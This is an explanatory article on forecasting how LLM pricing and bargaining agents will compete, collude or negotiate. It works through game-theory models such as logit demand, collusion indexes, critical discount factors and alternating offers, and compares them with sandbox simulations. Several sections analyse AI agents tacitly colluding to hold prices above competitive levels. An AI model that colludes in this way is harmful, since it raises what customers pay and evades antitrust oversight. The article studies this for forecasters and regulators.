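# Forecasting how AI agents will bargain, compete or collude: game theory and simulation compared

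## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as setting a price or making an offer, and adjusting to the results. Firms and consumers have started to hand commercial decisions to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. When these agents deal with one another, the resulting price or contract depends on what each of them does. Forecasters have two main ways to predict it. They can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to calculate an outcome from each party's incentives. They can also use simulation, running the agents in an artificial market and recording what they do.

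Suppose two shops in a town sell the same coffee grinder, and each owner lets an LLM agent set the price every Monday. A consumer group wants to know what customers will pay next month. Neither owner can answer, because the agents now choose the prices and neither owner sees the instructions the other shop has given its agent.

### Agents and their principals

Each shop owner is a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on markets with AI agents, uses the word for any party that deploys an agent, including a platform whose service agent deals with customers. According to the paper, people delegate to software for the same reasons they hire human agents: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the principal wants to stay anonymous.

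*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes the prompts, keeps track of the state of the task and calls outside tools. Two shops that rent the same model can therefore have different agents if their instructions and memory differ.

An agent also has imperfect information about what its principal wants. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the AI company Anthropic chatted with its model Claude for five minutes about their reading tastes, and agents then haggled over real books on their behalf. The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the employee's own on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals.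 Anyone forecasting such a market has to decide whether to use the employee's preferences or the agent's rough impression of them.

Businesses have begun to use AI agents commercially, though unevenly. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reported that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts. In retail, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes software that helps US businesses set prices by predicting how customers will respond, and reports that legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026. These tools are not necessarily LLM agents, and a person may still approve the price. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, noted in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that agents able to automate purchases had not yet reached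 the French market. It also found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. With so few suppliers, two competing shops could easily end up with agents that run on the same model. A forecaster cannot assume that two copies of one model will compete as two different models would.

### The two shops as a game

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. The payoff here is weekly profit. Suppose each shop pays $40 for a grinder and can charge either $100 or $80. If both charge $100, each sells 50 grinders a week and makes 50 × $60 = $3,000. If both charge $80, more people buy, so each shop sells 60 and makes 60 × $40 = $2,400. If only one shop charges $80, it sells 100 grinders and makes $4,000, while the other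 keeps 15 loyal customers and makes $900.

| | Shop B charges $100 | Shop B charges $80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges $100** | A makes $3,000, B makes $3,000 | A makes $900, B makes $4,000 |
| **Shop A charges $80** | A makes $4,000, B makes $900 | A makes $2,400, B makes $2,400 |

A player's best response is the action that earns it the most given what the other players do. If shop B charges $100, shop A does best by charging $80, which makes it $4,000 a week instead of $3,000. If shop B charges $80, shop A should still charge $80, which makes it $2,400 instead of $900. The same holds for shop B, so both charge $80, and each makes $600 a week less than if both charged $100.

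That pair of prices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium. At $100 each, either shop gains $1,000 by cutting its price, and in the two mixed cells the shop with the higher price gains $1,500 by matching the lower one. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Shahidi and colleagues point out that consumers and firms can each have good reason to adopt AI agents and still end up with a poor result collectively. For example, job applications have become so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times as many as before. In the grinder example, the shops lose from the equilibrium and the customers gain.

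The calculation so far treats the week as the only one. Economists call this one-shot play, and the price it yields, $80, is the competitive benchmark. Any higher price is supracompetitive. But the two agents meet every Monday, so their game is repeated, and a strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for reacting to what has happened so far. One such plan is to charge $100 until the other shop charges $80, then charge $80 forever. Against a rival with that plan, a price cut earns an extra $1,000 in the first week but loses $600 in every later week, so sellers who care enough about later weeks may both stay at $100. Charging $80 every week is still an equilibrium too, so the consumer group now has at least two possible answers instead of one.

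The owners could also reach $100 by talking. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes two merchants who meet in a tavern and consider raising their prices together. This is explicit collusion, which the law has long banned. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to punish a price cut. They make no agreement and exchange no messages, so an investigator has no meeting to uncover. Emanuele Tarantino, the European Commission's chief competition economist, has cautioned that the risk of AI agents colluding on their own calls for "serious reflections" from enforcers, according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. A high price alone does not establish tacit collusion. Two agents might both charge $100 because each repeats last week's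 price or misjudges demand, and a shop that cut its price would then face no punishment. A forecaster needs to distinguish the two cases because accidental high prices would collapse as soon as one owner installed a better agent.

### Forecasting by solving the game

To produce an equilibrium forecast, the forecaster lists the players and their possible actions, estimates the payoffs (for the shops, from sales records at different prices), and states what each player knows. The forecaster then assumes that every player chooses a best response and expects the others to do the same, and searches for the combinations of strategies that are equilibria. There may be one equilibrium or several, and an equilibrium may involve players choosing at random with particular probabilities.

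A small bidding game from Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, shows the calculation. Two agents bid for shares of a resource, such as network capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of both bids, and the whole resource is worth 2 to either of them. If agent 1 bids x₁ and agent 2 bids x₂, agent 1's payoff is

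2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

Agent 1's best response is the bid at which a small increase would add as much value as it costs, which gives 2x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The two agents are identical, so we can set both bids equal to x. The condition becomes 1/(2x) = 1, so x = 0.5. Each agent wins half the resource, worth 1, pays 0.5 and keeps 0.5. If both had bid 0.1, each would still have won half and would have kept 0.9. Like the two shops, both bidders would benefit from a joint change, but each would do better by abandoning it if the other kept to it.

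Players' information can matter as much as their payoffs. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that hold different estimates of what a product is worth to the buyer. If both agents aim to split the gain equally on a grinder that costs the seller $40, a seller's agent that puts the buyer's value at $100 will ask for $70, while a buyer's agent that puts it at $70 will pay no more than $55. They make no deal, even though they share the same idea of fairness. A forecaster who gave both agents the same estimate would have predicted a sale.

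These calculations don't depend on which language model is used or how its prompt is worded. The forecaster can therefore finish them before anyone has built the agents, and can change an assumption and see at once what follows. The drawback is that they assume every agent makes its best response. If an agent miscalculates, or gives weight to something other than its principal's profit, the solution describes agents that are better at maximizing profit than the ones in the town.

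### Forecasting by running the agents

A sandbox simulation is an artificial market or negotiation in which the actual agents run many times while the forecaster records their behaviour. (*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" differently, for a framework describing real economies of agents and how separate they are from the human economy.) The forecaster needs agents with the same model, instructions and memory that the shops use, and a market program that takes in the prices, works out how many grinders each shop sells and reports the results to the agents. One run might cover four simulated Mondays. After a few hundred runs from the same starting point, the forecaster has a distribution of outcomes, showing how many runs ended at $80, how many at $100 and so on.

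Yao and colleagues ran their bidding game in this way, with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent worked in a separate session and could not read the other's reasoning. Each round, a coordinating program collected all the bids, calculated the shares and sent back the results. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff converged on the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and their behaviour depended on the random first move. In a third prompt, the researchers told the agents that both sides would profit if they lowered their bids together, and advised them to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. These agents cut their bids and settled close to the outcome that was best for them jointly.

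The third result is weak evidence that language models cooperate on their own, since the prompt gave them the plan. It is better evidence of how much a simulation depends on having the right prompt. The single-round equilibrium was 0.5 under all three sets of instructions.

Anthropic re-ran every trading floor in its book market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Telling agents to bargain hard gave them only a slight advantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a request to be tougher changes an agent's manner, whereas Yao and colleagues changed the agent's goal in one case and supplied a full strategy in another. A forecaster who knows the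 rival shop's model but not its prompt should worry most about what goal the prompt sets.

Simulation replaces the assumption of best responses with other assumptions. The tested agents must match the ones that will be deployed, down to the model version, and the forecaster must know or guess which agent the rival will use. The agents must also behave in an artificial market as they would with real money.

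Both methods depend on an assumption about how customers react to prices, which is easy to overlook in a simulation. Suppose the town's customers are more loyal than in the table, so that a shop charging $100 against a rival's $80 keeps 45 buyers and the cheaper shop sells only 70 grinders. The expensive shop then makes $2,700, more than the $2,400 it would make by matching the cut. The cheaper shop makes $2,800, less than the $3,000 it would make if both charged $100. The best response to either price is therefore $100, and the equilibrium forecast moves from $80 to $100. A simulation with the old sales figures would also go wrong, however faithfully it reproduced the agents, because they would be reacting to profits that no shop in the town could earn.

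### Four things a forecast can get right

The level is the figure that the consumer group asked for, which is the average price. In other settings, it might be the profit per seller or the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal. A forecast of $80 gets the level wrong if customers pay $95.

The same forecast might still be right about direction, meaning whether the outcome rises or falls when one condition changes. Economists call such a prediction a comparative static. If the forecaster expects the price to drop from $100 to $80 when a third shop opens, and it actually drops from $95 to $90, both price levels were wrong but the direction was right. That may be enough for a regulator choosing between two rules. Direction is not always obvious, though. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a model in which an AI assistant picks out the two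 best products for each consumer from three of different quality, two of them sold on a platform. Easier comparison lowers both platform prices, relative to no AI, when the platform carries the high- and low-quality products. When it carries the high- and middle-quality products, both prices can rise, because the middle firm may prefer to lose its low-paying customers rather than cut the price for everyone else.

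Division concerns who gets the gain from a trade. If a customer values a grinder at $120 and it costs the shop $40, a sale creates a surplus of $80. At a price of $100 the shop gets $60 of that surplus, or 75%, and at $80 it gets half. In a negotiation, this share is often the only number the principals care about. The division can also differ from what the prices suggest. Xie cites a field experiment in which Dubé and Misra estimated that, compared with the best uniform price, personalised prices set by machine learning would raise the seller's expected profit by 19% and reduce total consumer surplus by 23%, even though more than 60% of consumers would be charged less. A forecast that most customers would pay less would have agreed with these estimates, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that customers as a group would gain.

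The last item is spread, the variation across repeated runs of the same situation. An equilibrium in which each shop picks one definite price has no spread, while an equilibrium with random choices implies a particular amount of it. Simulations routinely produce spread, and the forecaster can test it by checking how often real outcomes fall inside the range that covered, say, 90% of the runs. Suppose half of the simulated months end with both shops at $80 and half with both at $100. The average is $90, which no customer paid in any run. A national regulator watching thousands of such towns can use that average, but the consumer group is concerned with one town in one month and needs to know that the price will probably be $80 or $100.

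## Calculating an equilibrium forecast for competing sellers

The two coffee-grinder shops could charge only $80 or $100, so a small table covered every combination of prices. When sellers can charge any price, forecasting requires a formula that calculates sales from their prices. Most experiments on pricing algorithms use the formula from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It uses logit demand, a standard model of how customers divide among similar products. Economists have fitted this model to many real industries.

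### Demand and the competitive price

Each customer buys from one seller or buys nothing. A seller's pull on customers is a weight,

e^((a − p)/μ),

where p is its price, a is the quality of its product and μ measures how different the products seem to customers. If μ is close to zero, the products are nearly interchangeable and a tiny price cut wins almost everyone. Buying nothing, known as the outside option, has the weight e^(a₀/μ). A seller's share of customers, q, is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Its profit per period is (p − c)q, where c is the cost of one unit.

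The usual settings are a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0. At these values, the outside option and a seller that charges 2.00 each have a weight of 1, and a seller that charges 1.50 has a weight of about 7.4. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses these settings for a market with four sellers.

Suppose one of the four raises its price slightly. It earns a little more from each of its q customers, but its share shrinks at the rate q(1 − q)/μ, and each lost customer costs it p − c. At the best price, the gain and the loss are equal. This is the first-order condition:

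q = (p − c) × q(1 − q)/μ, which simplifies to p − c = μ/(1 − q).

The sellers are identical, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all charge the same price. We guess a price, work out each seller's share of customers, put that share into the formula, and repeat with the new price. At a first guess of 1.50, each seller has 24.2% of customers, and the formula gives 1.330. A second round gives 1.331, and further rounds don't change it. At that price each seller serves 24.6% of customers and earns 0.0815, while 1.7% of customers buy nothing.

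With two sellers, the same steps give a price of 1.473 and a profit of 0.2229 per seller. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, write the two-seller condition in another form and note that it has only one solution, so there is only one equilibrium forecast when the game is played once.

These figures are in arbitrary units. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) multiplies sales by 100, because "80.4 units" may be more natural for a language model than "0.804 units", and in some runs multiplies prices and costs by 3.2 or 10. A two-seller competitive price of 14.73 in a run scaled by 10 is therefore the same benchmark as 1.473 in an unscaled run.

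### The joint-monopoly price and the collusion index

If a single owner controlled all four products and raised their prices together, it would lose customers only to the outside option. The condition for the best common price becomes

p − c = μ/(1 − 4q),

where 1 − 4q is the share of customers who buy nothing. The solution is 2.054, at which 23.7% of customers buy nothing and each product earns 0.2011, about two and a half times the competitive profit. For two sellers, the joint-monopoly price is 1.925 and the profit is 0.3375 each.

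The joint-monopoly price is much more sensitive than the competitive price to the outside option, which lets customers buy from neither seller. Nisan and Zerah also solve the two-seller game without this option. The competitive price is then 1.50, barely higher than before, but the joint-monopoly price has no upper limit because customers must buy from someone. At competitive prices, fewer than two customers in a hundred take the outside option, so a forecaster who estimates demand from sales at those prices has little evidence about what matters most for the monopoly price.

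Calvano and colleagues place an observed profit π between the two benchmarks with a measure usually called the collusion index:

Δ = (π − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If all four sellers charge 1.60, each has 23.8% of customers and earns 0.1428. The index is (0.1428 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815) = 0.51. The sellers capture half of the extra profit, although the price has risen 37% of the way from 1.331 to 2.054. At 1.90 they capture 93% of it. The index therefore makes collusion look more complete than prices do, and a forecaster interested in customers' bills should report the price as well as the index.

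The index also falls once prices pass the monopoly level. If all four sellers charged about 2.71, they would lose so many customers that the index would return to zero, its value at a price of 1.331. Lee therefore reports a separate price index.

### Repetition and the critical discount factor

At the joint-monopoly price of 2.054, each seller can earn more by cutting its price. According to Lee's figures, a seller that charges 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.054 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08. Solving the first-order condition with the rivals fixed at 2.054 shows that the most profitable cut is smaller, to a price of 1.605, which earns 0.3552.

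Whether the price cut is profitable depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the sellers follow the plan described for the grinder shops, which economists call grim trigger. After one cut, all sellers return to the competitive price forever. This threat is credible because the competitive price is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

To compare profits at different dates, let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of profit next period. Write C for the profit from colluding, D for the profit in the period of the cut and N for the competitive profit. A seller that keeps to the plan earns C in every period, worth C/(1 − δ) today. A seller that cuts earns D once and N ever after, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the plan is at least as good when

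δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. For the grinder shops, it is (4,000 − 3,000)/(4,000 − 2,400) = 0.625. For four sellers in the logit game, it is (0.3552 − 0.2011)/(0.3552 − 0.0815) = 0.56. For two, it is 0.39, close to the figure of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues give.

| | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive price** | 1.473 | 1.370 | 1.331 |
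| **Joint-monopoly price** | 1.925 | 2.000 | 2.054 |
| **Competitive profit per seller (N)** | 0.2229 | 0.1202 | 0.0815 |
| **Joint-monopoly profit per seller (C)** | 0.3375 | 0.2500 | 0.2011 |
| **Most profitable price cut, to** | 1.662 | 1.624 | 1.605 |
| **Profit in the period of the cut (D)** | 0.4117 | 0.3744 | 0.3552 |
| **Critical discount factor** | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

These thresholds are easy to meet, though they are often treated as demanding. If sellers reset prices every week and discount future profits only at the interest rate, a discount factor of 0.56 corresponds to an interest rate of about 78% a week. At 10% a year, the weekly discount factor is 0.998, so discounting will almost never stop such sellers from colluding.

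The discount factor also has to include the chance that the market ends before next week. A principal may tell its agent to care only about the current week, which sets δ to zero whatever the interest rate. Slow reactions by rivals raise the threshold that δ must exceed. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), shows that a cheater who keeps its gain for T periods before rivals respond will be deterred only if δ^T exceeds the ordinary threshold. With four sellers and a delay of four weeks, the weekly threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.87. Agents that reprice within minutes lower it.

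Grim trigger is also only one possible plan. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a temporary price war, with profits below the competitive level, can deter cheating more effectively, so sellers slightly below the threshold might still sustain the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger among their learning algorithms, which punished a price cut for a few periods and then returned to high prices. The threshold is best used to compare markets.

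### Many equilibria and no single price

Once sellers are patient, the calculation stops producing a price. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general version of a result that game theorists already knew informally. Take any feasible set of profits that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against the most hostile behaviour by the others. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those profits. (With more than two players, a technical condition must also hold.)

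In the four-seller game, a seller can guarantee itself almost no profit. If prices can go as low as zero, three hostile rivals can hold its profit below 0.001. Any common price from just above cost to 2.054 can therefore be an equilibrium, as can many outcomes in which one seller earns far more than the others. Multiple equilibria also arise in the smaller laboratory game in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which has two firms, six possible prices and a 95% chance of continuing after each round. Under grim trigger, prices of 3 and 4 are both equilibria, in addition to the single-round equilibria.

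A known closing date restores a single answer if the shops are certain of each other's payoffs. In the last week no future punishment remains, so both shops cut prices. They then have nothing to lose by cutting in the week before, and so on back to the first. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long but finite game, a very small doubt about the other players' payoffs is enough to bring back nearly the full range of outcomes. An owner who has never seen the instructions given to the rival's agent has at least that much doubt.

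Agents that remember nothing about past prices can't punish a price cut, and agents that value only the current period aren't deterred by punishment. In either case, the competitive price is the only equilibrium. A forecaster should therefore check the agents' memory and objective before attempting a more elaborate analysis.

For everyone else, the equilibrium forecast of the level is a range from 0 to 1 on the collusion index, extending below 0 if price wars count. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little guidance on whether a given industry will reach a collusive equilibrium, or which one. Eighteen years later, Asker and Nocke (2021) still called the framework's predictive power poor in their survey, *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*. They also found it hard to explain why cartel members talk to one another so often, given the legal risk. One plausible reason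 is that agreeing on an equilibrium is harder than sustaining it, and the critical discount factor doesn't account for the difficulty of agreeing.

### Choosing among the equilibria

The oldest way forecasters have tried to narrow the range is to look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough that each player expects the others to choose it. A manufacturer's recommended price, last month's price or a round number could be one. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a focal point becomes less obvious as the number of sellers grows or as they differ more from one another. Agents built on the same model might choose the same focal point, which Lee gives as a reason to expect less collusion when the models differ.

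Knowing that agents like round numbers is useful, but in the logit game a forecaster still has to know which round number they will choose. Lee's agents never learn the demand formula, so neither 1.331 nor 2.054 stands out to them. Two natural candidates are 1.50 and 2.00. If four sellers settle on 1.50, the collusion index is 0.33, compared with 0.99 at 2.00.

Risk dominance, a criterion developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, accounts for the danger of being the only one to cooperate. In the simplest version, the forecaster picks the plan that does better against a rival who is equally likely to follow either of two plans. For the grinder shops, the two plans are grim trigger at $100 and charging $80 every week. A shop that opens at $100 against a rival at $80 makes $900 instead of the $2,400 it would make by also charging $80. Accounting for this possible $1,500 loss raises the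 discount factor needed for the high price from 0.625 to 0.81. The danger is greater with four sellers, because if each of three rivals independently cooperates with probability one half, all three cooperate only one time in eight.

This is a useful correction to the ordinary threshold, which treats the rival's cooperation as certain. But weekly discount factors near 0.998 also exceed the higher threshold, so the criterion would predict high prices in almost every market with two patient sellers. It also compares only the plans the forecaster has thought to list, and doesn't help the forecaster choose between $95 and $100.

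A third approach is to model how the agents learn and work out which prices they end up charging. Nisan and Zerah give the most precise result for this game. They define a domination-avoiding agent as one that learns to stop choosing a price if another price would almost always have earned more in the same period. When two such agents play the two-seller game, they eventually charge close to the competitive price nearly all the time. They drop the highest prices first, because a lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Once neither agent charges those prices, the next highest also earn less than a lower price, so the agents drop them too. They drop prices that are too low in a similar way, until only prices near 1.473 remain.

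The domination-avoiding class includes several standard learning algorithms, but low external regret isn't enough to place an agent in it. An agent has low external regret if, in the long run, it does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done. Nisan and Zerah construct agents with this property that reach arbitrarily high prices in the game without an outside option. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues also fall outside the class, because they take account of future profits and can learn that a price cut that raises profit now leaves them worse off later. Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to do the same.

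Of the three approaches, learning can narrow the range of prices the most, in the best case to a single price, if the forecaster knows the algorithm. This is not guaranteed for an LLM agent told to maximise long-run profit, because nobody has shown that it follows a domination-avoiding rule, and pursuing long-run profit requires it to look ahead.

### Predicting the direction of change

Theory can't predict the exact price, but it can show which changes make high prices easier or harder to sustain. The usual method is to calculate how a change in the market affects the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor (δ) at which the monopoly price can be sustained in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95 in their main simulations. Going from two sellers to four raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.56, so the monopoly price remains an equilibrium in both markets. Forecasting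 that collusion will weaken therefore requires an extra assumption, that sellers are less likely to reach an equilibrium when it is harder to sustain. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium.

Ivaldi and colleagues show that with identical products, the threshold for n sellers is 1 − 1/n, or 0.50 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. It rises because each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can take sales from more rivals. The logit thresholds also rise, and the competitive price falls from 1.473 to 1.331. But the joint-monopoly price rises from 1.925 to 2.054, because extra varieties attract customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Customers may therefore pay more if collusion survives the entry of another seller. It is safer to predict that adding sellers makes coordination less likely, and that the average price falls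 only if coordination breaks down.

When sellers are less patient, meaning their discount factor is lower, the highest price they can sustain falls, and in the logit game it falls gradually. With four sellers under grim trigger, the minimum discount factor is 0.56 for the monopoly price of 2.054, 0.46 for 1.90 and 0.26 for 1.60. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.5 therefore can't sustain the monopoly price with this strategy, but they can sustain 1.90 and keep 93% of the extra profit. In the market with identical products, collusion is either fully sustainable or impossible, so a forecaster who applied that model here would expect prices to collapse at 0.5, even though they need only fall slightly.

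*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers with different discount factors. Demand is linear, and each seller can charge only the collusive price or the competitive one. Collusion under grim trigger then requires both sellers' discount factors to meet the threshold, so it depends on the less patient seller. Pairing a patient seller with one that cares only about today should give the competitive price.

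That last prediction depends on allowing only two prices. In the two-seller logit game, suppose the patient seller charges 1.64. The impatient seller then maximizes its current profit by charging about 1.545, which is above the competitive price of 1.473 because its best price rises with its rival's. The patient seller earns 0.237, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price. It will keep charging 1.64 if its discount factor is at least 0.54 and it expects any cut to return both prices to 1.473 permanently. This is an equilibrium with an average price about 8% above the competitive benchmark, even though one seller ignores future profits. The mixed pairs in Keppo and colleagues' experiments ended about 10% above it. Unequal patience should lower prices relative to two patient sellers, but probably not all the way to the competitive level.

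The same restriction affects the thresholds. If a cheater in the two-seller logit game could cut its price only to 1.473, the critical discount factor would be 0.21. Allowing the more profitable cut to 1.662 raises it to 0.39. The formula of Keppo and colleagues also applies to other markets, as long as D is the profit from the best available price cut.

**Worse information about rivals.** Keppo and colleagues next let each seller detect a rival's price cut only with some probability. If seller B notices seller A's cut with probability ρ, seller A will keep to the collusive price when

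δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

In the two-seller logit game, seller A needs a discount factor of 0.39 to keep from undercutting if B always notices, 0.56 if B notices half the time and 0.87 if B notices one time in ten. A has less reason to hold back when B's data is poor, because A may get away with undercutting. To judge whether one seller will undercut, a forecaster should therefore find out what the other can see.

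Keppo and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms, but older work allows for them. George Stigler stressed in 1964 that secret price cuts make collusion hard to police. Edward Green and Robert Porter formalised the problem twenty years later, and Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti then worked out the most effective punishments. In a simple version presented by Ivaldi and colleagues, two shops each see only their own sales, and demand sometimes disappears for a week. A shop that sells nothing can't tell whether it was unlucky or undercut. If it always assumed bad luck, its rival could cheat freely, so some bad weeks must set off a price war even though nobody cheated. With identical products, a demand failure in one week out of five raises the patience threshold from 0.50 to 0.625, even if the price war lasts forever. If demand fails more than half the time, no amount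 of patience can sustain collusion.

The remedy is a price war just long enough to deter cheating, after which prices recover. Garrod and Olczak reach a similar result for sellers that watch whether their sales fall below a trigger level. When demand fluctuates little, only a price cut can push sales that low, so monitoring is perfect. Larger fluctuations mean that ordinary slumps also set off punishments. The theory then predicts that prices will alternate between high and low periods, so a month of low prices is weak evidence that the sellers have stopped colluding.

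## Calculating an equilibrium forecast for a bargain

A customer who faces a posted price can only buy or walk away. If the customer's agent can make a counteroffer, the forecaster has to predict whether the two sides will make a deal and how they will divide the gain. Take again a customer who values a grinder at $120 and a shop that pays $40 for it. These are their reservation prices, the highest price the buyer will pay and the lowest the seller will accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) calls the interval between them the zone of possible agreement, or bargaining zone. Any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the zone alone does little to narrow the forecast.

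### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a way to pick one outcome without describing the haggling. He set out conditions that the outcome should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If the two sides are in identical positions, they should gain equally. Removing deals that they would not have chosen anyway should change nothing, and neither should the units in which we measure each side's satisfaction. Only one rule meets all of these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises

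(u_B − d_B) × (u_S − d_S),

where u_B and u_S are the buyer's and seller's payoffs from the deal, and d_B and d_S are what they get if the talks fail. When both sides measure their payoffs in money, the rule gives them equal gains over failure.

If failure leaves both with nothing, the price is $80. If instead the buyer can get the grinder from another shop for $90 and the seller can sell it to a dealer for $50, failure is worth $30 to the buyer and $10 to the seller. The product becomes (90 − p)(p − 50), which is largest at p = $70. The buyer gets $50 of the $80 surplus because its alternative is worth more than the seller's.

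Nash assumed that the two sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. The equal split follows largely from the first assumption, so a forecaster can't use the formula to predict what happens when one agent is more patient or more skilful than the other.

### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the process of haggling. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. This can continue without limit. Each side has a discount factor below 1, so it values a given share less the later it receives it.

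Nash equilibrium rules out too few outcomes in this game. If a buyer vows to refuse anything less than 95% of the surplus and the seller believes the vow, the two are in equilibrium. Rubinstein therefore used subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy must remain a best response at every point the talks could reach. This requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

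Let the buyer propose first, with a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.8. Write x for the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and y for the seller's share when the seller proposes. A seller who rejects an offer can get y one round later, which is worth 0.8y now. The buyer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − 0.8y.

A proposing seller likewise offers the buyer 0.9x:

y = 1 − 0.9x.

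Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.2 + 0.72x, so x = 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. The grinder sells for $62.86. In general, the first proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no other equilibrium exists. Let m be the smallest share a proposing buyer gets in any equilibrium, and M the largest share a proposing seller gets. The seller accepts anything above 0.8M, so m is at least 1 − 0.8M. The buyer refuses anything below 0.9m, so M is at most 1 − 0.9m. Together, these mean m is at least 71%. The same argument with the buyer's largest share and the seller's smallest shows that the buyer can't get more than 71%.

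The table gives the buyer's share for this pair of discount factors and for four pairs that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used to test language models.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share if the buyer proposes first | Buyer's share if the seller proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% | 19% |
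| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 84% |

A forecaster can test three predictions of the model. First, the sides agree in the first round, because the opening offer gives the responder as much as waiting would. Second, the more patient side gets the larger share, unless the difference in patience is small enough for the order of offers to outweigh it. Third, each side does better as the first proposer than as the responder. Evidence from human bargaining supports the second prediction and contradicts the first. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which Backus and co-authors found that more patient buyers paid less, but also that offers converged over several rounds.

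Outside options affect the price differently here than in Nash's formula. With equal patience and rapid offers, each side gets $40 of the surplus. A buyer who could get only $30 by going to the other shop would never leave, so the price stays at $80, whereas Nash's formula gave $70. If the other shop charged $65, leaving would be worth $55 to the buyer, and the seller would have to match that price exactly. Binmore and colleagues reconcile the $70 and $80 prices by looking at why talks end. The $70 price is right if the main danger is that an outside event ends the talks and sends both sides to their alternatives. If the talks end only when one side chooses to leave, an alternative has no effect unless it is worth more to that side than the bargain.

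The discount factor is also hard to choose for a software agent. Liang and Xu distinguish between what the principal actually loses from delay and the patience written into the agent's prompt. LLM agents can exchange offers within seconds, and the principal loses very little by waiting that long. As the time between offers shrinks, the first proposer's advantage disappears and the split depends only on the two sides' relative impatience. In the 0.9 and 0.8 example, the buyer's share approaches 68% whoever makes the first offer.

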